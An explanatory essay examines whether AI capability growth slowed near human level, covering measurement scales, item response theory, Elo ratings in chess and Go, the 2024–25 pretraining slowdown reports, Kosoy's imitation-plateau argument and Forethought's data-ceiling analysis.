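# Whether AI Intelligence Growth Has Slowed Near Human Level, and Why It Is Hard to Measure

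## What it would mean for growth to slow, and what a measure would need

Large language models are AI systems that learn from very large collections of text and other data and can then answer questions, write software and carry out longer pieces of work. Researchers call the most capable models at any given time frontier models. Each generation of frontier models has outperformed the one before, and the current ones match or pass people on many tasks. Some people who follow the field think that growth in general ability slowed as models approached human level, some think it has continued at the old rate or faster, and some doubt that existing tests could settle the matter. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that anyone can use to compare models.

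Developers first pretrain these models to predict large amounts of mostly human-made data, which gives them a great deal of knowledge. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the models try tasks and the training procedure adjusts them towards the attempts that scored well. Reinforcement learning is easiest where a program can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code.

Developers train a reasoning model to write out steps of thought before it answers, so it can spend more or less time on a question. Such models were still new at the start of 2025. Developers now train all major general-purpose models with reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, according to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, a Transformer article by the leaders of the International AI Safety Report, an expert survey of the evidence. Improvements increasingly come from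 work after pretraining, according to heise online's summary of the latest edition, *AI Safety Report 2026*. This matters to the dispute over whether growth has slowed because gains from one stage can shrink while gains from another grow.

### Three questions in one

The claim that AI progress has slowed near human level combines three questions: whether the rate of improvement has fallen, whether it fell because models neared human ability, and whether anyone could tell using existing measures.

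AI improvement could slow near human level without human level being the cause. For example, companies might run short of chips or money when models happened to be close to human level. There would be stronger evidence that human level was the cause if skills slowed at different dates, each as models caught up with people in that skill. If every skill slowed in the same year, a shared cause such as a shortage of money or data would be more likely.

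The tests alone can also make growth appear to slow. Most tests are written for people, so the maximum score is often not far above a good expert's. Scores must flatten as they approach that maximum, however fast the models are improving.

### Order, intervals and ratios

Saying that growth has slowed is a claim about quantities, and not every set of numbers can support it. The psychologist S. S. Stevens supplied the standard vocabulary in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He sorted scales into four types by how their numbers can be changed without losing information, and three of those types matter here.

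Exam ranks form an ordinal scale. The first-place candidate did better than the second, but the gap could be one mark or thirty, and any other numbers in the same order would carry the same information. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which one unit means the same amount everywhere, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* contrasts Celsius on this point with the Kelvin scale, which has a true zero. Running times form a ratio scale, which also has a true zero, so 20 seconds is twice 10 seconds. Stevens thought that psychologists usefully assessed intelligence on "ordinal scales which try to approximate interval scales".

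A ranking is enough to show that one model is better than another. Showing that growth is slowing or accelerating requires comparing the gain in one period with the gain in the next, and that comparison has no fixed answer if the units are unequal. A ranking can still show that growth has stopped, if new models no longer outperform old ones at all on a test that has room for higher scores, but it cannot show that growth is continuing at a lower rate.

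Researchers in education met this problem long before anyone tested language models. American schools have often reported achievement in grade equivalents, on which the median pupil gains one unit a year by definition. On scales that statisticians estimate from patterns of right and wrong answers, the same pupils' yearly gains usually shrink as they get older. Schulz and Nicewander (1997), in *Grade Equivalent and IRT Representations of Growth*, concluded that two equally acceptable scales can lead to opposite findings about rates of growth. In their example of 160 boys, the average boy grew 7.3 centimetres between his third and fourth birthdays and 1 centimetre between his seventeenth and eighteenth. On an "age-equivalent" scale, both gains come to about one year.

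We can tell that boys are growing more slowly by seventeen because a centimetre is the same length at any age. School achievement has no such unit, so the choice of scale can determine the finding. The economists Bond and Lang studied two datasets in which a test-score gap between groups of American children appeared to widen in the early school years. Plausible changes of scale that kept the children in the same order reversed the widening in one dataset and greatly reduced it in the other.

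### The logistic curve

Psychometricians, the specialists in mental testing, have tried to construct the missing unit from success and failure themselves. Their method, item response theory, treats ability as latent: nobody observes it directly, and the statistician estimates it from who got which questions right. The simplest version is the Rasch model, which Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, sets out. Write θ for a person's ability and δ for a question's difficulty, both on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer is then

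P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The chance of success, plotted against ability, follows an S-shaped curve called the logistic curve. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and their natural logarithm, the log-odds, is exactly θ − δ. Each extra unit of ability therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.7, whatever the starting level.

| Ability above difficulty (log-odds) | Odds of success | Chance of success |
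|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |

Suppose the three rows represent three models released a year apart. The chance of success rises by 23 percentage points in the first year and 15 in the second, which looks like a slowdown. The log-odds rise by one unit each year, which is steady growth. The odds rise by 1.7 and then by 4.7, which looks like acceleration. All three columns are based on the same set of answers and rank the models in the same order.

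Two more years at the same pace would take the score to 95% and then 98%, gains of 7 points and 3. Earlier, the same pace would have taken the score from 12% to 27% in one year and to 50% in the next. So a model that improves steadily on this measure of ability will seem to speed up until its score reaches 50% and slow down after that. How fast its score rises depends on the test's discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Fuller versions of the formula multiply θ − δ by a number that represents discrimination.

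Psychometricians disagree about whether log-odds are equal units of ability, so the log-odds column may not give the true rate of growth. Ballou reports that some regard the ability scale as an interval scale, some as merely ordinal, and others as arbitrary. One can stretch the scale unevenly, change the shape of the curve to compensate, and fit the data exactly as well as before. The units are equal only if the pattern of answers meets strict conditions. For example, if one question is harder than another for one examinee, it must be harder for every examinee. Two models violate this condition if geometry is harder than programming for one and easier for the other. Ballou considers the conditions difficult to verify even for schoolchildren.

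### From the score to ability in general

Even a perfect scale for test results would measure only test results. In *General capability* (August 2026), Gregory Lewis argued that it takes two steps to get from a score to what people care about. The first is from the score to the thing tested, say from six marks out of ten to skill at answering mathematics questions of that kind. The second is from that skill to mathematical ability, or to ability in general.

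Lewis allows that neither step has to be secure for claims about order. If one person scores six and another four, the first is probably better at mathematics, even if the connection is loose. Claims about size need both steps to hold almost like laws of nature, and it would be absurd to call the first person 50% better at mathematics. Both steps do hold for sprinting. Someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because a sprint time is very nearly what people mean by speed. Football is more typical. A stopwatch measures a footballer's running speed on a ratio scale, and faster players are better, other things being equal, but nobody thinks football ability rises in proportion to running speed.

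The value of a percentage point can also differ from task to task. An autopilot that is right 99% of the time is useless, because nearly all the value is in the last fraction of a per cent. A system that made scientific breakthroughs in 1% of its attempts would be transformative, and raising the rate after that would matter less. Lewis uses these examples to show that a small gain in score can be a large gain in usefulness, or the reverse, at any point on a benchmark.

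Inferring real ability from a test score requires what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. AI benchmarks have a poor record on construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences with a team of 29 experts. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what was being measured, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

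A benchmark's label may not accurately describe what it measures. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranked the models. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" were distinct abilities and the tests captured them, two reasoning tests should agree with each other more than a reasoning test agrees with a knowledge test, but often they did not. Models may have something like a single general ability that all of these tests measure, or the tests may share some incidental feature, and rankings alone cannot show which explanation is right. In support of the second, Desai and colleagues found cases where benchmarks with a common format agreed more closely than benchmarks with a common subject.

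One reader, replying to Lewis, objected that even temperature involves a choice of scale, since one could argue that the step from 10 to 100 kelvins equals the step from 100 to 1,000. That is true, but physicists have useful laws that are written in kelvins, and no comparable laws tie benchmark scores to ability. Lewis finds some hope in the history of thermometers. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, and early scientists reached a common scale by going back and forth between theory and measurement. But he thinks AI measures are worse than the early thermometers, because different measures give curves of different basic shapes.

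He also concedes that people can rank gaps of very different sizes without measuring them. The United States and North Korea, for example, plainly differ more in democracy than Iceland and the United States do. By the same reasoning, a drastic slowdown in AI might be obvious to everybody. But a fall of a third in the growth rate would not be, and most of the dispute is about changes of about that size.

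### Why doubtful cases multiply near human level

These difficulties exist at any level of ability, and more arise as models approach human level. Some of a test's official answers may be wrong, which matters far more when models miss three questions in a hundred than when they miss half. On hard questions, experts may disagree about the right answer. A model may be ahead of people in one skill and behind them in another, so it has no single position relative to "human level", which itself ranges from a beginner to the best person alive. And when a model's work goes beyond what the examiner could have done, the examiner may be unable to check it. In remarks published by Fortune (2025), Russell Wald of Stanford University said that people still surpassed AI in very few categories of task, and that benchmarking was getting harder as a result.

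This unevenness is called "jagged intelligence". In people, skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things, but The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* notes that this is not so for AI. This is consistent with the finding that benchmarks with different labels rank models alike, because a new model can beat its predecessor at nearly everything and still have a profile of strengths and weaknesses that no human has. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* adds that AI looks uneven, and people do not, because people have made themselves the standard.

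### What "raw intelligence" might mean

Some people accept that AI products keep improving but say that the "raw intelligence" underneath them has stalled. They often use the phrase loosely. For example, Obegi (2026) wrote in a February blog post that raw intelligence gains had slowed, citing Elo ratings. A model's Elo rating rises when users prefer its answers to another model's, and users can prefer an answer for its tone or length as well as for the intelligence behind it.

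A stricter meaning would be ability apart from knowledge, thinking time and tools. To exclude knowledge, an examiner would need problems that nothing in the training data helps to solve. To exclude thinking time, the model would have to answer at once, without writing out steps. To exclude tools, it would have to work without web search or the ability to run programs. No agreed measure excludes all three, and it is not clear that one should, since nobody judges a mathematician by what she can prove without time to think.

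Growth looks much slower if a measure counts only what models can do without written-out reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how long a task, in human working time, models can manage without such reasoning. That length has been doubling about half as fast as in an earlier study of software tasks, which let models reason in writing and found a doubling every 182 days. Redwood Research attributes the difference to reasoning models, saying that most gains since GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, have come from written-out reasoning. However, the two studies used different kinds of task, and Redwood's questions included some factual recall, so its results still partly reflect knowledge.

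## Chess and Go programs, which were measured past human level

Ability at chess and Go could still be measured after programs passed the best people. The rules determine who has won, so no examiner needs to be as strong as the players, and programs can be tested against one another. There is also little doubt about what a score means because, as Lewis notes, being good at a game is almost the same as being likely to win it.

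### Elo ratings

Most chess rating lists use a system that the physicist Arpad Elo invented. A player's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, and it moves further when the result was unexpected. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A against B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The Elo system counts a win as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Its formula is the Rasch model again, with an opponent in place of a question and a different unit. A lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1, and every extra 120 points or so doubles the odds, whatever the starting level. Equal gains in rating are therefore equal gains in the log-odds of winning, as long as the formula fits the results.

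A chess program rated 3,600 would be 718 points above the highest rating any person had reached by 2020, Magnus Carlsen's 2,882 in May 2014. Dividing that gap by 400 gives about 1.8, and ten to the power of −1.8 is about 0.016, so the program's expected score against Carlsen would be 1/1.016, or about 98%. In a 100-game match, Carlsen could expect about three draws and no wins.

### How long the crossing took

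In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and future of AI, found that programs took about 49 years to cross the human range. It counted the human range as 800, a typical beginner's rating, to Magnus Carlsen's 2,882.

The starting date is 1957, when the first complete chess program played at about 800. That figure comes from an unsourced graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and another unsourced graph shows a machine above 1,000 in 1950. The end date of 2006 is firmer. That year the engine Rybka reached 2,902 on the list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which rates programs from thousands of games against one another. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match does not prove a higher rating. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* nevertheless uses 1997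 as the end date, which would shorten the crossing to 40 years.

Engines kept improving. The summary of the 2020 page gives about 11 more years of gains, although its dates, 2006 to 2020, span 14. By July 2020 the best engine was rated 3,558.

The evidence for Go is thinner. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) estimated that programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner level to beating the best human. The first Go program dates from 1968, and programs were probably better than human beginners by 1987, but that date rests on informed guesses because early programs rarely played in tournaments and so had no ratings. In May 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in a three-game match. That October, a new version beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. Grace reasoned that the new version was better than Ke Jie if the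 old one could have beaten him in just 11% of games, since the new version's odds of 8 to 1 over the old one would cancel the old one's odds of 1 to 8 against him. She counted three years of gains after the match, to 2020. For both chess and Go, the count of years past human level stops when AI Impacts published its pages, and neither page reports that progress had ended.

### A long crossing is different from a slowdown

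Chess programs gained about 2,100 rating points between 1957 and 2006, or 43 a year, and 656 points between 2006 and 2020, or 47 a year. Part of the later gain came from faster computers. When the Swedish testers introduced new hardware in 2008, the average program on their list gained 120 points. Without those points, the later rate is about 38 a year, still close to the earlier one.

AI Impacts also looked at the best program's rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018, which can reveal a dip just before human level that an average over 49 years could hide. The period includes both candidate dates for when programs passed the best people. Progress was very regular and close to a straight line. The largest departure was a jump in 2008, equal to about four years of ordinary progress.

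Chess programs took a long time to cross the human range, but their progress, measured in rating points gained per year, did not slow. They took so long because the range is wide. About 2,100 points separate a beginner from a champion, and a program that gains 43 points a year needs about half a century to cover them.

Games against people can make a program's progress seem to fade soon after it passes human level, even if it is still improving at the same rate. Suppose a program gains 45 rating points a year. In about 18 years, it goes from 400 points below the human champion to 400 above, and its expected score against the champion rises from 9% to 91%. In the next nine years, it gains another 400 points, but its expected score rises only to 99%. Games between engines would still show the usual gains over those nine years.

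Human level has also risen. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, 2024) found that the best players improved markedly in the late 1990s, with personal computers and the internet, and again in the late 2010s, with engines based on neural networks. This hardly affects the dates when engines passed human level, because Carlsen's record rating is 31 points above Kasparov's best, and engines gain that much in less than a year.

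Go did bend near human level, but upwards. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, rated four versions of AlphaGo:

| Version | Date | Elo rating | Notable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | Beat the European champion, Fan Hui |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 |
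| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

The largest gain, about 1,100 points in ten months, came just after a version had beaten one of the strongest players in the world, probably because AlphaGo Master used a new learning algorithm and network design. These ratings are less reliable than human ones, because programs that play mostly against related programs get unrealistically high ratings. DeepMind's researchers included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation to limit this. For the decades before 2015, the strength of early programs can only be guessed, so we cannot tell whether Go's rate of progress changed.

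### Programs that learn from their own games

The historical record combines the effects of new methods, faster chips and changes in the number of people working on the problem. These stay fixed during a single training run, so it provides a second test of whether progress slows near human level. If the last improvements needed to match the best human players were unusually hard to find, a program that started with random moves should improve more slowly as it approached their level.

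AlphaGo Zero started in that way and learned without any human games. Its neural network takes a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search then uses the network to try out continuations, running 1,600 simulations for each move, and usually finds a better move than the network alone would. The program plays both sides of a game this way. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's move choices more closely and predict the winner more accurately, and the improved network makes the next search stronger.

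Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo Zero's learning "progressed smoothly throughout training". It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and beat it by 100 games to 0 after 72 hours. The team also trained an identical network to imitate expert human moves. That network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours.

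Gains per day shrank as training went on. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a longer run of 40 days, which produced the version rated 5,185. The first day and a half was enough to reach about 3,700, and the remaining weeks added about 1,450 points, though the comparison is rough because the long run used a larger network. Diminishing returns to training time are common, but in Go the program kept improving until it was far above human level.

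The successor, AlphaZero, used one learning method for three games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained a separate copy on each game for 700,000 steps. AlphaZero passed the champion program in shogi (Japanese chess) after 110,000 steps, AlphaGo Lee in Go after 165,000, and the leading chess engine, Stockfish, after 300,000. Stockfish was already far stronger than any person. AI Impacts estimated AlphaZero's final chess rating at just under 3,500 from a small graph in that paper. If the chess run did level off, it did so about 600 points above the best human rating.

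### Draws and the shrinking unit

Draws are one reason Elo ratings are hard to interpret above human level. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Its score of 64% corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points. In shogi, it won 90 games, drew 2 and lost 8 against the champion program, Elmo, for a score of 91% and a lead of about 400 points. Silver, Hubert and their co-workers warned that frequent draws compress the Elo scale in chess, so the two leads are not comparable, although the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes the difference in playing strength as larger in shogi.

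Many experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly. If so, a perfect engine could not reliably beat a nearly perfect one from the normal starting position, and ratings would level off near perfect play, far above human level.

Organisers reduce the number of draws by starting engines from unbalanced positions, in which one side has an advantage. Each engine plays each position from both sides, so the better one can outscore the other by winning with the advantage and drawing without it. According to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, the final of the main engine championship had 81 draws in 100 games in the season that ended in February 2019. The 2026 final had 36, and Stockfish won it 59–41 despite losing 23 games. The number of draws most likely fell because the openings were more unbalanced.

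Pohl (2026), who runs long tests of Stockfish from such openings, recorded 39,000 games in which White won 36.5%, Black won 0.1% and the rest were draws. These games mostly measure how well White exploits an advantage and Black survives a disadvantage. Lewis points out that the engines would never reach these positions in normal play, and he asks whether the tests measure another part of chess skill or skill at a different game.

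The measured gain also depends on the choice of openings and opponents. Stockfish's developers announced that version 19, released in September 2026, was up to 44 points stronger than version 18, while Pohl's tests found a gain of 30. An engine's absolute rating is even less certain than its gain over the previous version. Version 18 has 3,875 points on Pohl's list, and *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives it 4,093 and 3,829 on two lists for chess with shuffled starting pieces. Pohl has stopped calling his numbers Elo because he thinks engine ratings lost their connection to human ratings when engines became superhuman. The 98% in the worked example depends on that connection still holding.

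On Pohl's tests, Stockfish gained 94 points between June 2023 and September 2026, or about 30 a year, compared with 47 a year on the Swedish list before 2020. Both figures show that engines were still improving, but we can't tell from them whether progress slowed. Pohl compares the versions on the same kind of computer, which leaves out gains from faster hardware, and his openings make his points a different size from the Swedish list's.

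### Winning odds are not amounts of skill

Even a perfect Elo scale would measure only the odds of winning. The best engines would never lose to a person, however many games they played, but Lewis doubts that anyone would call them infinitely better at chess. Although they find moves that no person would, he thinks they win mainly because they don't make clear mistakes, and that a player at that level has to make one to lose. Avoiding mistakes is a large part of chess skill, but not all of it.

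Elo points in one game also do not convert into points in another. The stronger player wins more reliably at tennis than the stronger team does at football, and luck matters more in backgammon than in chess. When luck often decides a game, the whole human range spans fewer Elo points, even if people differ in skill just as much.

Using a single rating also means assuming that a player who beats strong opponents will beat weak ones. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that this assumption can fail badly. They trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a leading Go program, by having it play many games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It won nearly every game by luring KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

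In the trick, KataGo builds a connected group that loops around some of its opponent's stones, misjudges how safe the loop is, and loses all of it. Amateurs easily learn to see the danger. AlphaGo Zero had shown a milder version of this unevenness when it learned "ladders", a capturing sequence that people are taught in their first lessons, only late in its training.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

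- KataGo's developer had added examples of the trick to its training. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker, but a retrained attacker won about nine games in ten with a slight variant.
- The researchers ran nine rounds of an arms race, in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. A new attacker, trained with less than a twentieth of the defender's computing power, then won about four games in five.
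- They replaced the type of neural network. The new program reached professional level and fell to the same kind of attack.

More search time helped KataGo only partly. One attacker won more than half its games even when KataGo searched about a thousand times as much as superhuman play requires. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never need to learn about such positions.

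This limits what we can conclude from a rising rating. KataGo's May 2024 network was stronger than its December 2023 network, but new attackers beat both. Average play improved far past human level, yet a weakness remained that a human beginner can learn to avoid.

### What games have and general intelligence lacks

The chess and Go records are strong evidence against the idea that progress must slow at human level. Both games have two unusual advantages: the rules settle the result of every game, and a stronger program gives the next one a harder opponent.

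Most intellectual work has neither. There is no rule for deciding which business plan or history essay wins, so people have to judge, and chatbot ratings based on people's votes depend on what the voters like. A fixed test such as ImageNet, a collection of pictures to classify, does not get harder as programs improve. One could calculate Elo ratings from any test by treating each question as an opponent, but Lewis's objection to reading amounts of ability from test scores would still apply.

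The same two advantages made the training possible. AlphaGo Zero learned from 29 million games in its 40-day run, and the rules determined the correct result of each one. The World Economic Forum (2017) noted that Go is a tightly constrained game in which both players see everything, "without the messiness of most real-world problems". It added that such simulations are not feasible for many practical problems.

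## The slowdown reported in 2024 and 2025, and the argument that learning from people levels off

Go programs stopped needing human games in 2017, but language models still learn most of what they know from people. In 2024 and 2025, many people in the field came to think this source of progress was running out. They pointed to disappointing models, and some also argued that progress from imitating people should slow at human level in particular.

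### What the press reported in 2024

Until 2024, AI companies improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining, using larger networks, more text and more computing power. In November 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters and Bloomberg soon published similar accounts of disappointing results at other companies. In a note on such coverage, *AI's scaling struggles are putting innovation at a crossroads*, the market research firm EMARKETER warned of diminishing returns and a possible plateau.

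Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, made the reports more credible by telling Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had levelled off. In a talk that December, he predicted that pretraining as we know it would end, because there is only one internet to learn from. A year later, he said that the age of scaling had given way to an age of research. According to *AI Scaling Limits and the Research Paradigm*, a set of notes on his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he thought further progress would need new algorithms, artificially generated data and models that learn from being used.

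Sutskever was talking about pretraining, and by then OpenAI had found another way to improve its models. It had previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, two months before the reports, and announced a stronger one, o3, that December. METR, a group that tests AI models, found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that o3 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 110 minutes. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and METR thought the pace might have quickened since 2024, so progress on these tasks did not slow even if gains from pretraining did.

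Sutskever's point about learning from use has held up better. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, reports that models still show little sign of learning from experience. The group had models play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly to see whether they would improve with practice, as most people would.

### GPT-4's long lead and two disappointing successors

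Epoch AI also has the clearest evidence that progress paused for a while. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months.

The best score on the index therefore did not rise for about a year. But GPT-4 was still far below experts at most difficult work, so the pause is unlikely to have happened because models had reached human level. A more likely cause is that OpenAI was well ahead and its rivals needed a year to catch up. The best score has also risen faster since 2024 than it did before.

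How long a model holds the top score depends on how often companies release models as well as on how fast models improve. Suppose the best score rises by 12 points a year. If a new leader appears once a year, it scores 12 points higher than the last one and stays on top for a year. If a new leader appears every three months, it scores 3 points higher and stays on top for three months. So a small gain over the previous model is not proof that progress has slowed, and the short leads since GPT-4 do not prove that it has sped up.

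OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 under the name GPT-4.5. It was the company's largest model so far, and it knew more and made up fewer facts than GPT-4o, the standard model at the time. It also beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics and hard science questions, but o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model, beat both. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service that July. GPT-4.5 is the best evidence for the slowdown reports because the larger pretraining run produced a better model, but at a price few customers wanted to pay when reasoning models gave better results for less money.

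GPT-5 disappointed many users and commentators when it came out in August 2025. They had waited more than two years for a successor to GPT-4, but they were comparing it with o3, which had been available for four months. Outside researchers estimated that OpenAI had used less computing power to train GPT-5 than it had used for GPT-4.5. If they were right, GPT-5 did not test whether larger training runs still produced better models.

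OpenAI's models kept improving. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes per task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra model scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes, so the higher score did not come from working longer.

### Why copying people might take a model only so far

A shortage of text could slow AI at any level of ability. When GPT-3 was OpenAI's leading model, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a reason AI might slow near human level in particular, which she called the imitation plateau.

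Her argument starts from a limit on learning algorithms, which can only consider explanations they have room to represent. Learning theorists call a problem realizable if the learner can represent the true explanation, and some algorithms that do well on realizable problems fail on unrealizable ones. The world as a whole is not realizable for any learner, because it contains too many things more complicated than the learner. But a learner with enough computing power could represent a human mind, which is much smaller than the world.

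An algorithm that works well only on realizable problems, where the correct model is one it can represent, would do badly if it had to learn about the world directly. But it could learn to imitate people, who get by in a world they can't fully represent. It would then reason roughly as well as a person without having the ability that lets people learn to reason that way. More computing power would make the imitation more accurate but would improve the algorithm's reasoning little beyond human level.

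Kosoy expected such an imitator to outdo people in some ways. It could run faster, copy a person on a good day, and make fewer random mistakes. For example, if a person is right nine times in ten, an imitator that makes three independent attempts and takes the majority answer will be right 97% of the time. But a majority vote doesn't help with a question that none of the people the imitator learned from could answer. On Kosoy's theory, AI could take over much of human work and then stay near human level until somebody found the missing ingredient.

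The plateau might be short. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level imitator could probably run it much faster than human thought and use it for AI research. A lack of data could make the plateau longer. There are far fewer skilled AI researchers to imitate than people in general, and imitating weeks of connected thought may require much more data than imitating a few minutes of it.

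A simpler argument, which assumes no flaw in the algorithm, is that copying a skill is easier than discovering one. A student can learn calculus in a year, though mathematicians needed centuries to develop it. A model that trains on human writing gets the results of all those centuries at once. After that, it has to make its own discoveries by trying new things and finding out whether they work, so progress would continue beyond human level, but more slowly.

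Both arguments imply that each skill will level off as models catch up with the best people they learned from, which will happen at different times for different skills. They don't imply that progress will stop at the level of any one person, because nobody is a leading expert in law, chemistry and programming at once. A model that only equalled the best person in each field would have a wider range than anyone alive. It might also notice connections between fields that people miss because no one knows all of those fields well enough.

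### Predicting people can require knowing more than they do

An AI that learns by imitating people might also surpass them. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of advanced AI, illustrates this with the astronomer Tycho Brahe. In the late 1500s, Brahe carefully recorded where the planets appeared in the sky, but he never worked out the laws of their motion. Johannes Kepler later found those laws with the help of Brahe's data.

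The best way to predict what a person will write can be to understand something that the person did not. For example, a model that has read only texts written up to 1601 might have to predict the next position of Mars in Tycho Brahe's journal. Mars sometimes appears to move backwards across the sky. A model that had worked out how planets move would predict those reversals better than Brahe could, and training would reinforce whatever parts of the model made that possible.

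So a model that imitates people can in principle surpass them, but it may not in practice. Training rewards accurate predictions however the model makes them, and astronomers before Kepler predicted the planets' positions fairly well using systems of circles that had little to do with the real laws. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that language models trained on orbits have failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

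Most writing also differs from Brahe's journal of observations of the sky because its content comes from the writer. When a writer makes a mistake, training rewards a model for predicting it. A pretrained model could therefore have the knowledge to answer correctly and still give the wrong answer a person would have given. If so, its answers could level off near human level while its knowledge kept growing.

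### Learning from results

Reinforcement learning is a more direct way past human level, because it doesn't need human answers. AlphaGo Zero trained without human games, and a language model can learn from any problem whose result a developer can check.

This also answers one of Kosoy's doubts. Others had suggested that a model could improve by imitating written-out thoughts, including its own. Kosoy objected that an imitator can't tell which features of a train of thought help reach the goal and which are only wording. Reinforcement learning can roughly separate the two, because over many attempts the useful steps lead to correct results more often.

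The success of reinforcement learning does not refute the imitation plateau, which was a claim only about learning by imitation. If reinforcement learning was what models needed to get past the plateau, it arrived before they had caught up with experts at most difficult work, which would explain why no long plateau appeared. If it works only where results are easy to check, other skills could still level off. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), what models learn through reinforcement learning still seems to carry over only weakly to other kinds of task.

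Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, published that analysis in September 2026. The group concluded that data limits slow AI progress but are unlikely to stop it from accelerating. Data shortages had already reduced the gains from larger pretraining runs, and progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with a bigger internet. But reinforcement learning and other new techniques kept up the overall pace.

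Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that developers can easily get from human experts or from things people have built. Below the ceiling, developers can improve their data by collecting it more carefully. They filter out poor web pages, and OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Other companies have AI reproduce complicated software that people wrote.

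There is no human work above the ceiling to collect, so AI has to produce the better examples itself. For instance, it could think about a problem for a long time and then train on the result. Forethought expects this to be harder but possible, partly because setting a difficult problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. Some exercises that experts build for reinforcement learning already produce data above the ceiling.

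The extra difficulty would slow progress once, as AI passed the ceiling, and progress could then speed up again. Suppose each advance would normally take three-quarters as long as the one before, and that every advance above the ceiling takes 50% longer than it otherwise would:

| Advance | Months with no ceiling | Months if AI passes the ceiling after the first advance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
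| 2 | 9 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 7.6 |

The second advance takes longer than the first, so progress does slow near human level, and human level causes the slowdown. But the third advance takes less time than the first. Someone who measured progress only up to the second advance would see a slowdown and could easily mistake it for the start of a plateau.

Forethought's argument is theoretical, and it has not measured the effect. Its conclusion depends on each advance taking less time than the last, which it expects once AI can do AI research. If advances took longer and longer instead, the ceiling would add to the slowdown. Forethought also accepts that a shortage of computing power could prevent the acceleration, even if a shortage of data would not.

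Researchers can already look for the effect, because data in many fields has been getting close to the ceiling. If progress in those fields has not slowed, the effect is probably small. Forethought thinks it plausible that progress has not slowed, but gives no figures.

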